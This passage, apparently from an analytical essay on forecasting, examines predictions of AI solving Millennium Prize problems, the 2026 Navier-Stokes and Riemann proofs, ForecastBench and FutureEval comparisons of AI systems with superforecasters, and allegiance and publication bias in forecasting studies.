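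Smaller crowds answered two related questions on Metaculus. By November 2025, 230 forecasters had answered isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), and they put the chance at 38 percent. On the other question, 61 forecasters gave September 2031 as the median date for the next solution by anyone. If who solves the next problem has nothing to do with when, these forecasts together imply about a 19 percent chance (0.5 × 0.38) that AI will solve one by September 2031, close to the LEAP median.

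Forecasters gave a later date when the question was worded more strictly. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) covered only an AI working alone to solve a problem, with the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035 when 17 people had answered, and June 2035 by November 2025, with 20 forecasters.

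In July 2025, two almost identical markets titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* were open on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. Prices implied a 31 percent chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029 in the first market, which apparently had 53 traders, and a 55 percent chance in the second, which apparently had 46. The first market split the years after 2029 into four options and the second into fewer, longer ones, which may explain part of the gap. The rest is probably noise from having so few traders.

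### How one superforecaster reached 40 percent

The panelist in the interview is Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and one of Murphy's co-authors. He began with the question's wording. "Substantially assist" seemed subjective to him, although the question defined it as requiring three of five specialist mathematicians to agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. "Solved" seemed clearer. He took it to mean that the Clay Institute accepted the solution under its prize rules, which require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

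The two-year wait between publication and approval left little chance that the 2027 question would resolve yes. Someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, and the Clay Institute would have had to approve it as soon as the wait ended. Mayland put the chance at 2 percent and noted that the Clay Institute had taken about seven years after the Poincaré proof was published to announce that it met the conditions.

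He then looked for a base rate. The interviewer suggested one solution every 25 years, because mathematicians had solved one problem since 2000. Mayland thought this rate was too high because the problems were much older than the prize. He estimated their average age at roughly 100 years, with one solved in that time.

He did not turn either version into a probability, but the arithmetic is short. Six of the problems stayed open for the 25 years after 2000 and the Poincaré conjecture for about three, which makes 153 problem-years with one solution. From September 2025 to the end of 2030, the six remaining problems would add about 32 more. If the rate of solutions stays the same, the chance of at least one more is

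1 − e^(−32/153) = 19 percent

With seven problems open for 100 years each, the divisor is 700 and the chance falls to 4 percent.

The 19 percent estimate is the better of the two because it leaves out the years before 2000. The Clay Institute chose only problems that were still open in 2000, so those earlier years could not contain a solution, and counting them makes the problems look harder than they were. But even the 19 percent is nearly useless, because it comes from a single solution. The 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate gives a chance by 2030 of anywhere from about 0.5 to 69 percent. The rate also describes mathematicians working without modern AI, and they were starting to work with it.

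Mayland next considered AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks and said he did not know how relevant they were. He warned himself against assuming that problems that are hard for people must also be hard for a machine.

Hassabis's statement influenced him most. He could not judge the mathematics, so he considered whether Hassabis was exaggerating or was "a serious person", and decided to give the statement a lot of weight. For 2040 he also relied on his view that very powerful AI would probably exist by then. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He thought he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it, and settled on 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

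Mayland's 40 percent forecast for 2030 is hard to reconcile with his own reading of the rules. To count by the end of 2030, a solution would have to be published by the end of 2028, and the Clay Institute would have to act much faster than it did on the Poincaré proof. If Mayland gave the institute an even chance of acting that quickly, he must have put the chance of a publishable AI solution by 2028 at 80 percent, the same chance he gave official recognition by 2040. He seems to have applied the two-year rule more strictly to his 2027 forecast than to his 2030 one.

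### Two problems in eleven weeks

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. OpenAI said it would not seek the prize.

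Hassabis's forecast was therefore about two months too early, and the solution came from a rival company. Panelists who relied on him were right about AI, but partly for the wrong reason.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, rather than as an ordinary paper (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day a group of independent mathematicians reported that every step had passed several proof-checking programs.

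In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

### Did the forecast event happen?

In the ordinary sense of the words, AI has now solved one Millennium problem and helped to solve another. Whether the LEAP question resolves yes depends on how LEAP's organizers interpret their rule. It requires credible reports by the Clay Institute that a solution was found by AI or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. Neither the prize nor the two-year wait appears in the rule.

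The Clay Institute has come close to making such a report. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's news, says the problem "has apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement of a "found and formally verified" proof of the Riemann hypothesis a moment of enormous historic significance, but adds that a rigorous human understanding of the proof is still to come. A lenient judge could resolve the question as yes today.

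A judge who shares Mayland's reading would have to wait years. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the two-year waiting period starts when a solution is published in a refereed outlet. The institute can relax its conditions for the outlet if specialists advise that the published solution is probably correct, and it can change any of its rules, but in its December statement it defended the unhurried pace. If a journal published the Riemann proof in the middle of 2027, the earliest possible award would be in the middle of 2029. On this reading, the 2027 question will resolve no, and the 2030 question is still open.

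Other clauses could also cause disputes. The LEAP mathematicians might have to decide whether the AI's part of the Riemann proof "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a draft proof of more than 900 pages written without AI, though he says it is far from ready. The Metaculus question about an AI "operating independently" probably excludes the Riemann proof, since Alpöge guided the AI, but may allow the Navier-Stokes solution.

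Forecasters evidently disagreed about the question's wording from the start. On Mayland's reading, the chance of a yes by 2027 was close to zero, yet a tenth of the experts put it at 44.5 percent or higher. Those experts were almost certainly forecasting whether AI would solve a problem, not whether the solution would meet the prize's formal requirements in time. Many panelists with low forecasts, by contrast, argued that the two-year rule made a yes by 2027, or even 2030, nearly impossible whatever AI could do.

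The median of 20 percent for 2030 therefore mixes forecasts of two different events. A panelist who saw a 40 percent chance that AI would solve a problem in time, and a 50 percent chance that the Clay Institute would then recognise the solution by 2030, would answer 20 percent. So would a panelist who saw a 20 percent chance of a solution and ignored the Clay Institute's rules, even though the first panelist thought a solution twice as likely. Two questions would have distinguished these forecasts, one on whether specialists would accept an AI proof as correct by 2030 and another on whether the Clay Institute would recognise it by then.

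### What the forecasts would score

The Brier scores depend on the same choice. If the 2030 question resolves yes, the median forecast of 20 percent scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and Mayland's 40 percent scores 0.36. The table gives the scores for both dates and both possible rulings.

| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| 2027: Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| 2027: median expert, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
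| 2030: Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2030: median expert, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

On the lenient reading, both questions resolve as yes, and Mayland did better than the median expert for 2030 but worse for 2027. If the Clay Institute takes as long as it did over the Poincaré proof, both questions resolve as no, and Mayland did worse for 2030 but better for 2027, even though the mathematics is the same.

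Even if the 2030 question resolves yes, that would be little evidence about who forecasts better. An event with a 20 percent chance happens one time in five, so the median expert may have been right about the odds. Mayland gave the event twice the probability that the median expert did, so someone who began by trusting the two forecasts equally should then be 67 percent confident in Mayland's. The evidence is weaker still because Mayland was one of 58 superforecasters, some of whom were bound to give high numbers.

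More questions would help, but many would be needed. Suppose a forecaster says 40 percent on many independent questions, a rival says 20 percent, and the true chance is always 40 percent. The first forecaster's Brier score will be better by 0.04 on average, but on any one question it will be either 0.28 better or 0.12 worse. The average lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 100 questions. Navier-Stokes and Riemann do not count as two independent questions, because both came from the same surge in AI's mathematical ability, as did the Olympiad gold medals that the 2022 forecasters had thought unlikely.

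The result also can't rank the methods. Experts and superforecasters gave the same median, so both score about 0.63. If the Manifold markets also resolve as a yes, the first will score 0.48 and the second 0.20. This gap between two markets on the same question is wider than the gap between the first market and the LEAP median. Markets would seem far better than expert panels at foreseeing unprecedented events if we looked only at the second market, but their advantage would be much smaller if we looked only at the first.

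### How forecasters changed their minds

LEAP panelists had begun to expect more of AI before the proofs. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question for the first time, asking how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040 on a scale up to 10, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are small given how quickly AI advanced in the nine months between the surveys.

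Forecasts about mathematics moved much more after September. Williams reports that in a later LEAP survey superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Less than four months of the year remained after the Navier-Stokes announcement, so their forecast was equivalent to nearly 30 percent a year or more. The 2025 median of 20 percent by 2030 is equivalent to about 4 percent a year, though some of the difference between the two rates comes from the prize rules. The Riemann proof still surprised the superforecasters, even after they had raised their estimate sharply.

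It surprised nearly everyone else too. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that the central Metaculus estimate for a solution was 2035 days before Alpöge's announcement, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. The Metaculus date had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters on the site don't update their numbers, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. The Good Judgment Project's formula dropped old forecasts for this reason. But fresh forecasts could be wrong as well. Claude itself, asked about a 40-day window, gave a 0.05 percent chance and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

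Within about a week of the Riemann announcement, the price on real-money markets for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answer it can quickly check. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, although he thought that 5 percent had been too low. The Riemann news alone would justify the jump only if the proof was more than 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is resolved before 2028 as in one where it is not.

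## AI systems compared with the best human forecasters

Claude's 0.05 percent forecast for the Riemann hypothesis missed badly, but one forecast is little evidence of how well AI systems forecast. Two continuing tests, ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, provide far more. They give AI systems hundreds of new questions every few months, whereas Green's ranking of role-play was based on nine conflicts. Both tests compare the systems with some of the best human forecasters.

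The tests use only questions about the future because a language model's training text may include the outcomes of past events. Green had the same problem with people, and he reduced it by disguising the conflicts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that the ideal test collects forecasts of future events and scores them as the events resolve.

### How ForecastBench works

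Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute tests AI systems on a new set of 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program generates the other half from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and so on.

The comparison has much less data from humans than from AI systems. In *The Copier Line*, an independent reanalysis of the data, Dominus (2026) reports that 39 superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. AI systems had answered up to 3,076 resolved market questions, none of which were among those 57.

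The Institute adjusts for difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different questions. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market gives an event an 80 percent chance and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90 percent has a squared error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market. The superforecasters' average squared error on their 57 questions was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

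An AI system that beats the market by 0.0173 on its own questions therefore ties with the superforecasters. This comparison is fair only if the market was equally hard to beat on both sets of questions. Dominus found that forecasters do better against the market when its price is close to 50 percent, but that the superforecasters' mix of prices changed their expected score by only 0.0006. If the markets have improved since 2024, the adjustment can't correct for it, and the AI systems would look worse than they are.

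### The July 2026 announcement

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best AI model. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up.

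The best of these AI systems, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. On 29 June, according to Dominus, this system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on database questions in May.

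The Institute also tested whether luck could explain the superforecasters' remaining overall lead. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a lead at least as large as the one observed would arise 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14 and 16 percent. None of these results is statistically significant, though a small, real lead would often produce similar results.

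In Dominus's figures, Cassi's adjusted score on market questions was −0.0220 by August, 0.0047 better than the superforecasters' score. The confidence intervals around the two scores imply a margin of error of about 0.024 on that difference. Cassi's system could therefore be worse than the superforecasters by as much as the superforecasters' whole lead over the market, or better by even more.

Most AI systems are far below this level. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus argues that they don't need the correction because others had named them before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the Institute had singled out Cassi because it scored best on much of the same data.

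### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment responded a week later with *Not So Fast*, objecting that the Institute had compared constantly improving AI systems with a 2024 snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in.

This is a good reason not to claim that AI matches superforecasters working at their best. The Institute warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. But De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Unless the Institute forbids this, the new round will compare AI systems with people who use AI.

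Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The Institute regards market questions as the better test of judgement because they are often about one-off events, but some, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend mostly on data that a computer can look up. Doing well on these does not show that AI would do as well on the questions Good Judgment's clients ask, for which there is often little data.

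The company's third concern is that models may copy market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters each market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus's analysis shows how much this matters. On the benchmark's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50 percent scores 50.

| Forecaster on market questions | Index |
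|---|---|
| Institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The Institute's own models would have done better by submitting the price unchanged. Copying the price can't explain Cassi's score, though, even if its system looked up a more recent price than the one it was given. The superforecasters saw the old price too, so the comparison with them is fair in that respect.

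Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of forecasts of US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did as well as the market, and its explanations cited market prices as an important source. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. But there are only about eight such decisions a year, and the AI system forecast decisions that had already been made.

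### Ten professionals against ten bots

FutureEval avoids relying on an old human baseline. Metaculus runs a tournament about every four months in which developers' AI forecasting programs, or bots, compete for $50,000 in prizes. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus, the "Pros", answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

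Metaculus chose the ten bots for the comparison by their results on the questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not get into the team by being lucky on the 99. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The score for a question is

100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. If the bus drivers strike after the bots said 60 percent and the Pros said 70 percent, the bots score −15. If the teams had given the opposite forecasts, the bots would score +15.

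Metaculus has made this comparison in six seasons. The last range in the table is an estimate from the published average and p-value.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
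| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The seasons are not perfectly comparable, because Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, and the Pros' lead tended to be larger on those. But the improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be due to chance.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. This means that if the teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would turn up 93.5 percent of the time. It does not mean there is a 93.5 percent chance that they are equally good. The average and the p-value together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is why the range in the table is wide. If the Pros typically gave 70 percent to what happened, the bots' equivalent figure could be between about 66 and 74 percent.

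A season this noisy has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of about 9 points. It would almost certainly have detected leads as large as the Pros had in the first half of 2025, so the bots have closed most of the gap. But if the Pros' true lead were 3 points, a season like this would fail to detect it about 85 percent of the time. Even with the smaller spread of the spring results, confirming a lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,700 questions. That is about 17 seasons at 99 questions each, and the bots will have changed long before then.

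In spring, the Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the two teams' average scores were nearly the same because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen only about once in a hundred times.

The bots also depend more than the Pros on being combined. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The best single bot in spring scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding weaker bots lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.1. As in the intelligence tournament, a few forecasters with good records beat a much larger crowd.

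AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition for people and bots. On 20 August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, according to de Neufville. He works with Preseen, which enters bots, but he describes the Cup as more like an exhibition than a stringent head-to-head contest.

### A cheap way to retest the older methods

Language models could make it much cheaper to test role-play, Delphi and structured analogies. Green needed hundreds of people for his role-plays, but a program could run thousands of sessions with models playing the union and the bus company.

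ForecastBench already includes one experiment whose design is suitable for comparing forecasting methods. The Institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Scores were better with the price in 29 of 30 runs, and since nothing else differed, the price must be the reason. The Institute could replace the price with a role-play, a round of Delphi feedback or a list of rated analogies, and rank the methods on hundreds of events.

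Neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval compares these methods. The best systems use some similar ideas, and in Cassi's system, the model that reviews the others' reasoning works rather like a Delphi facilitator. But developers change many things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one change. Metaculus surveyed bot makers and used the 58 responses to calculate how bots' features correlated with their scores. The developers chose those features themselves, so a feature could look useful merely because better developers chose it.

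A fair retest with language models would need new conflicts, because the models may have read Green's papers, which reveal how his conflicts ended. Structured analogies beat unaided judgement by 14 percentage points on Green and Armstrong's eight conflicts. If that gap varies from conflict to conflict about as much as role-play's lead over the game theorists did in 2002, 16 new conflicts would be enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference that large. The result might not hold for human experts, who may draw on personal experience that a model lacks.

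### Questions the tests leave out

A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as whether a bus strike will end within a week if the city hires replacement coaches. These questions matter most to people making decisions, but they are hard to score because a forecast counts only if the condition comes true. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander interviewed thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and the Institute is preparing a new test.

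Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show causation. A strike might end quickly after the city hires coaches only because the city waits to hire them until the union is close to giving in. The Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes, which they can't do with a real strike.

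There is also little evidence about long-range forecasts. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved within about five months. In early 2026, Good Judgment noted in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the benchmark's longer-range questions were still pending. The results so far therefore cover forecasts weeks to months ahead, roughly the same range as the intelligence tournament.

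AI is one of 17 subjects covered by FutureEval's questions, but Metaculus's spring analysis breaks the results down by type of question rather than by subject. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. Earlier in the summer of 2026, shortly before the Navier-Stokes announcement, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

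Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI forecasting would improve. In LEAP's February 2026 report, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Less than five months later, Cassi's system had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions and was not statistically distinguishable from them overall.

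## What the studies share: few events, allied authors and missing results

ForecastBench and FutureEval add hundreds of new questions every few months, but most rankings of human methods come from one-time experiments. These experiments vary greatly in size. The table lists the main ones.

| Result | Events | Forecasts | Participants | Compared with | Run by | Repeated by an unconnected team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
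| Role-play won | 8 conflicts | 564 | 492 role-players, 23 game theorists, other students | Game theorists and unaided students | Green, partly with Armstrong's data | Apparently not |
| Structured analogies won | The same 8 conflicts | 156 | 41 experts | Unaided experts | Green and Armstrong | Only in a simplified form |
| Delphi won | 16 studies, many with almanac questions | Not pooled | Mostly students | Average of separate individuals | Many teams | Yes |
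| Delphi tied | 10 factual questions | 440 group answers | 227 students | Meetings, nominal groups, small markets | Graefe and Armstrong | Partly, in older studies |
| Weighted polls won | 261 questions | About 500,000 | More than 2,400 | Play-money market | Good Judgment Project | Partly, by IARPA staff using the project's forecasts |
| Superforecasters won | 136 questions | Many per person | About 1,100 | Ordinary forecasters | Good Judgment Project | No, but Tetlock's later institute found a similar gap |
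| AI experts beat superforecasters | 4 AI questions | At most 676 | Up to 169 | Superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute | Partly, in Steinhardt's contest |

The forecast total for role-play comes from Green's 2004 working paper and covers all three methods. The forecast and participant numbers for structured analogies come from his thesis, which reported an earlier stage of that experiment.

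The role-play experiments covered eight conflicts, and the poll experiment covered 261 tournament questions, about 33 times as many. If forecasts about the same event have a correlation of 0.5, forecasts about the eight conflicts can't be worth more than 16 independent forecasts, however many students take part. The limit for the 261 questions is 522.

The studies also differ in design. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to markets and polls, and the intelligence community chose the questions, so the project could not pick ones that suited its methods. Green chose the conflicts himself and compared game theorists who answered by e-mail with students who answered in classrooms. The superforecaster comparison used many questions, but its two groups differed in experience as well as skill.

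The largest improvements come from the smallest studies. Role-play reduced error by 47 percent on eight conflicts, while weighted polls reduced it by 10 to 20 percent on 261 questions. In his commentary on Green's first experiment, Armstrong wrote that forecasting studies seldom find such large gains, and that combining forecasts, one of the field's more important techniques, reduces error by about 12 percent. Role-play may really be that much better for conflicts, but small studies also produce large gaps by chance, and researchers are most likely to write those up.

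### Who chose the events

Green wrote that he neither looked for nor avoided conflicts that resembled familiar problems in game theory, but he could still have favoured a method without meaning to.

The effect of one omission can be checked, because Armstrong's 2001 chapter reports results for five conflicts and Green used only four of them. The fifth appears to be a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters, a professional society, and the publisher John Wiley. According to Armstrong, role-play put the chance that the two would cancel their contract at 42 percent, and unaided judgement put it at 12 percent. They did cancel it. Adding this case to Green's six would lower role-play's average from 64 to 60 percent and unaided judgement's from 28 to 26, so leaving it out hardly affected that comparison. But it was another conflict in which most role-plays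 ended the wrong way, and the game theorists did not forecast it.

Armstrong asked game theorists to suggest real conflicts for a test, but they did not respond. Researchers could instead select conflicts by a rule, such as using every pay dispute that a national mediation service took on in a particular year. Similarly, a program generates half of ForecastBench's questions from databases.

Questions can share a cause even when nobody picked them to suit a method. All four AI results in the 2022 tournament depended on the same improvement in language models, and more benchmarks would have added little evidence. If the correlation between benchmark results is 0.5, 20 benchmarks provide as much evidence as 1.9 independent questions, and adding more can never bring the total above two.

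Green's eight conflicts are more independent of one another. A sit-in by Dutch artists, a dispute over a dam on the Euphrates and an American takeover bid are almost unrelated, so the eight conflicts provide close to eight independent tests. Some of the AI studies have more questions but fewer independent events.

### Researchers who test their own methods

Armstrong and Green developed and promoted the methods that did best in their experiments, and they had close ties to the journal that published much of the work. Armstrong helped found the *International Journal of Forecasting*, which published 67 of his 118 articles listed in RePEc, a database of economics research. Green rated his own 2002 study against 32 principles for evaluating forecasting methods, and judged that it did well on 28 and poorly on three. Armstrong, who supplied most of the role-play data, had written the principles,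 and he checked Green's ratings and agreed with them.

The tournament researchers have ties too. The company Good Judgment grew out of the Good Judgment Project, and Tetlock, who helped lead the project, now runs the institute that compares superforecasters with experts and AI systems.

Psychotherapy researchers have studied allegiance in more depth than forecasters have. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, analysed 240 trials, comparing those whose authors had a stake in the therapy, for example because they had developed it, with those whose authors had none. They measured success with an odds ratio, the odds of a good outcome with the therapy divided by the odds without it. This ratio was 1.31 times as large when the authors had a stake (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66),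 and 2.39 times as large (1.15 to 4.99) when a researcher had developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists.

Applying a bias of that size to the results in Green's 2004 working paper shows what it would mean for forecasting. Role-play forecasts were correct 62 percent of the time, against 32 percent for unaided judgement. The odds of a correct forecast were therefore 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, with role-play and 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, without it, an odds ratio of 3.5. Dividing that ratio by 1.31 or 2.39 and converting back gives the percentages below.

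| Method | Unaided judgement | Reported accuracy | If inflated 1.31 times | If inflated 2.39 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 32 | 62 | 55 | 41 |
| Structured analogies | 32 | 46 | 39 | 26 |

Role-play would stay ahead of unaided judgement even with the larger bias, though by much less. Structured analogies would keep half their lead with the smaller bias and lose all of it with the larger one.

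The real bias in forecasting studies could be smaller. Patients and clinicians often rate the results of therapy, and their hopes may influence the ratings, whereas forecasts are checked against events, such as whether a company bought its rival. Researchers still make choices that can affect the score, including how to describe a conflict and what to do with awkward cases. In the nurses' dispute, two of the 22 role-play groups ran out of time without an agreement. Green asked them what they thought would have happened, and counted both as correct because they picked the right answer. Without them, role-play's score falls only from 82 to 80 percent, but several such choices could add up.

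In 12 of the 30 groups of trials that Dragioti and colleagues compared, researchers without a stake found larger effects than those with one. They found no significant allegiance effect for cognitive behavioural therapy, or in trials that checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as intended. The equivalent check in forecasting would be for an outsider to watch the role-plays and confirm that the organisers gave no hints.

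Munder and colleagues tested whether researchers' favourite treatments do better in studies only because they are more effective, and found no support for that explanation. If it were right, researchers' preferences should have been unrelated to the results in the comparisons Munder's team analysed, but the association was substantial. *Average effect sizes* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in education. Studies that a programme's developers ran or commissioned reported much larger effects than independent studies did, and this was not simply because the developers' programmes were better.

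Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 earlier meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between researchers' preferences and trial results. The size of the correlation was related to whether the meta-analysts already believed in allegiance bias.

Promoters who test their own methods are usually defended on the grounds that often no one else is willing to do the work, and Green's experience supports this. Of the game theorists he e-mailed, 95 replied that they would not take part. Most of those who gave a reason said they were too busy, and 18 said either that their specialty or game theory in general did not suit the problems, or that they had too little information. Armstrong wrote that someone who believed in game theory should repeat the study, and Green made the same invitation. Their experiments are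 valuable because there would otherwise be almost no evidence on role-play, but the results are still just as open to bias.

*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (2025) describes therapy trials that use promoters' enthusiasm by having each treatment's supporters plan and supervise their own side. It also recommends thinking of allegiance as a common tendency to believe in one's own ideas, not as a deliberate attempt to distort results.

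The intelligence tournament came close to this design. Five research programmes used their own methods on the same questions and the sponsor scored the forecasts, but the programmes differed in too many ways at once. A trial for conflicts could be simpler. Green's side could run the role-plays, game theorists could forecast however they liked, each side could nominate half of the conflicts, and a third party could write the descriptions.

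### Results that may never have appeared

Researchers usually measure publication bias in one of two ways. They can take a registry, a public list where researchers record studies before seeing any results, and count how many of those studies were later published. Or they can draw a funnel plot, which charts each study's result against its size. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the large ones, so if the small ones with disappointing results are missing, somebody probably held them back.

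Neither is much use for the experiments in the table. Most of them took place before social scientists commonly registered studies in advance, so readers can't check what the researchers originally planned. A funnel plot needs about ten comparable studies with an effect size from each. Only the comparison of Delphi with averaging has enough studies, but Rowe and Wright counted wins without calculating effect sizes. The table's studies therefore don't directly measure publication bias for any of these methods.

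Tournament organisers publish questions and record forecasts before the outcomes are known, which partly substitutes for a registry. Provided that researchers report every question, they can't drop an event that went badly, but they can still try 20 formulas and promote the best one.

We can still work out how much bias would undermine a result. Suppose Delphi and averaging are equally accurate, but researchers publish 73 percent of Delphi's wins and 41 percent of its defeats, the rates the Cochrane review found for medical trials. Delphi would then win about 64 percent of the published comparisons (73 / (73 + 41)) instead of half. Its chance of winning at least 12 out of 14 would rise from 0.6 percent to 7 percent. Delphi's record would still be evidence that it beats averaging, but no longer strong evidence.

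Role-play's lead over game theorists is about as fragile. Role-play won on all eight conflicts, but adding two missing conflicts on which it lost would raise the two-sided p-value from 0.008 to 0.11. Green dropped one such conflict, Panalba, for a sensible reason, so one more unpublished loss would be enough.

Green did look for unpublished evidence on game theory when he e-mailed 474 addresses, but he received only 18 replies, at least six of them automatic. That is too few to rule out the existence of unpublished studies.

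### How often forecasting results hold up

Repeating a study is the best protection against both publication bias and allegiance. In *Replications of forecasting research*, Evanschitzky and Armstrong (2010) found that replications made up 8.4 percent of the empirical papers in the two leading forecasting journals between 1996 and 2008. Elsewhere in management science, the figure ranged from 2.2 percent in the *Journal of Marketing Research* to 18.1 percent in the *American Economic Review*.

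Of the replications, 35.3 percent fully supported the original finding, 45.1 percent partly supported it and 19.6 percent did not support it at all. These percentages are consistent with 18, 23 and 10 papers out of 51. If there were 51, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that did not support the finding at all is about 11 to 32 percent.

These rates may not apply to role-play or Delphi, because the count covers forecasting research of every kind, much of it on statistical models, and researchers don't choose papers to repeat at random. They may pick results that look doubtful or have easily obtained data. Still, the figures show that published forecasting results often need at least some qualification when rechecked, and that most are never rechecked.

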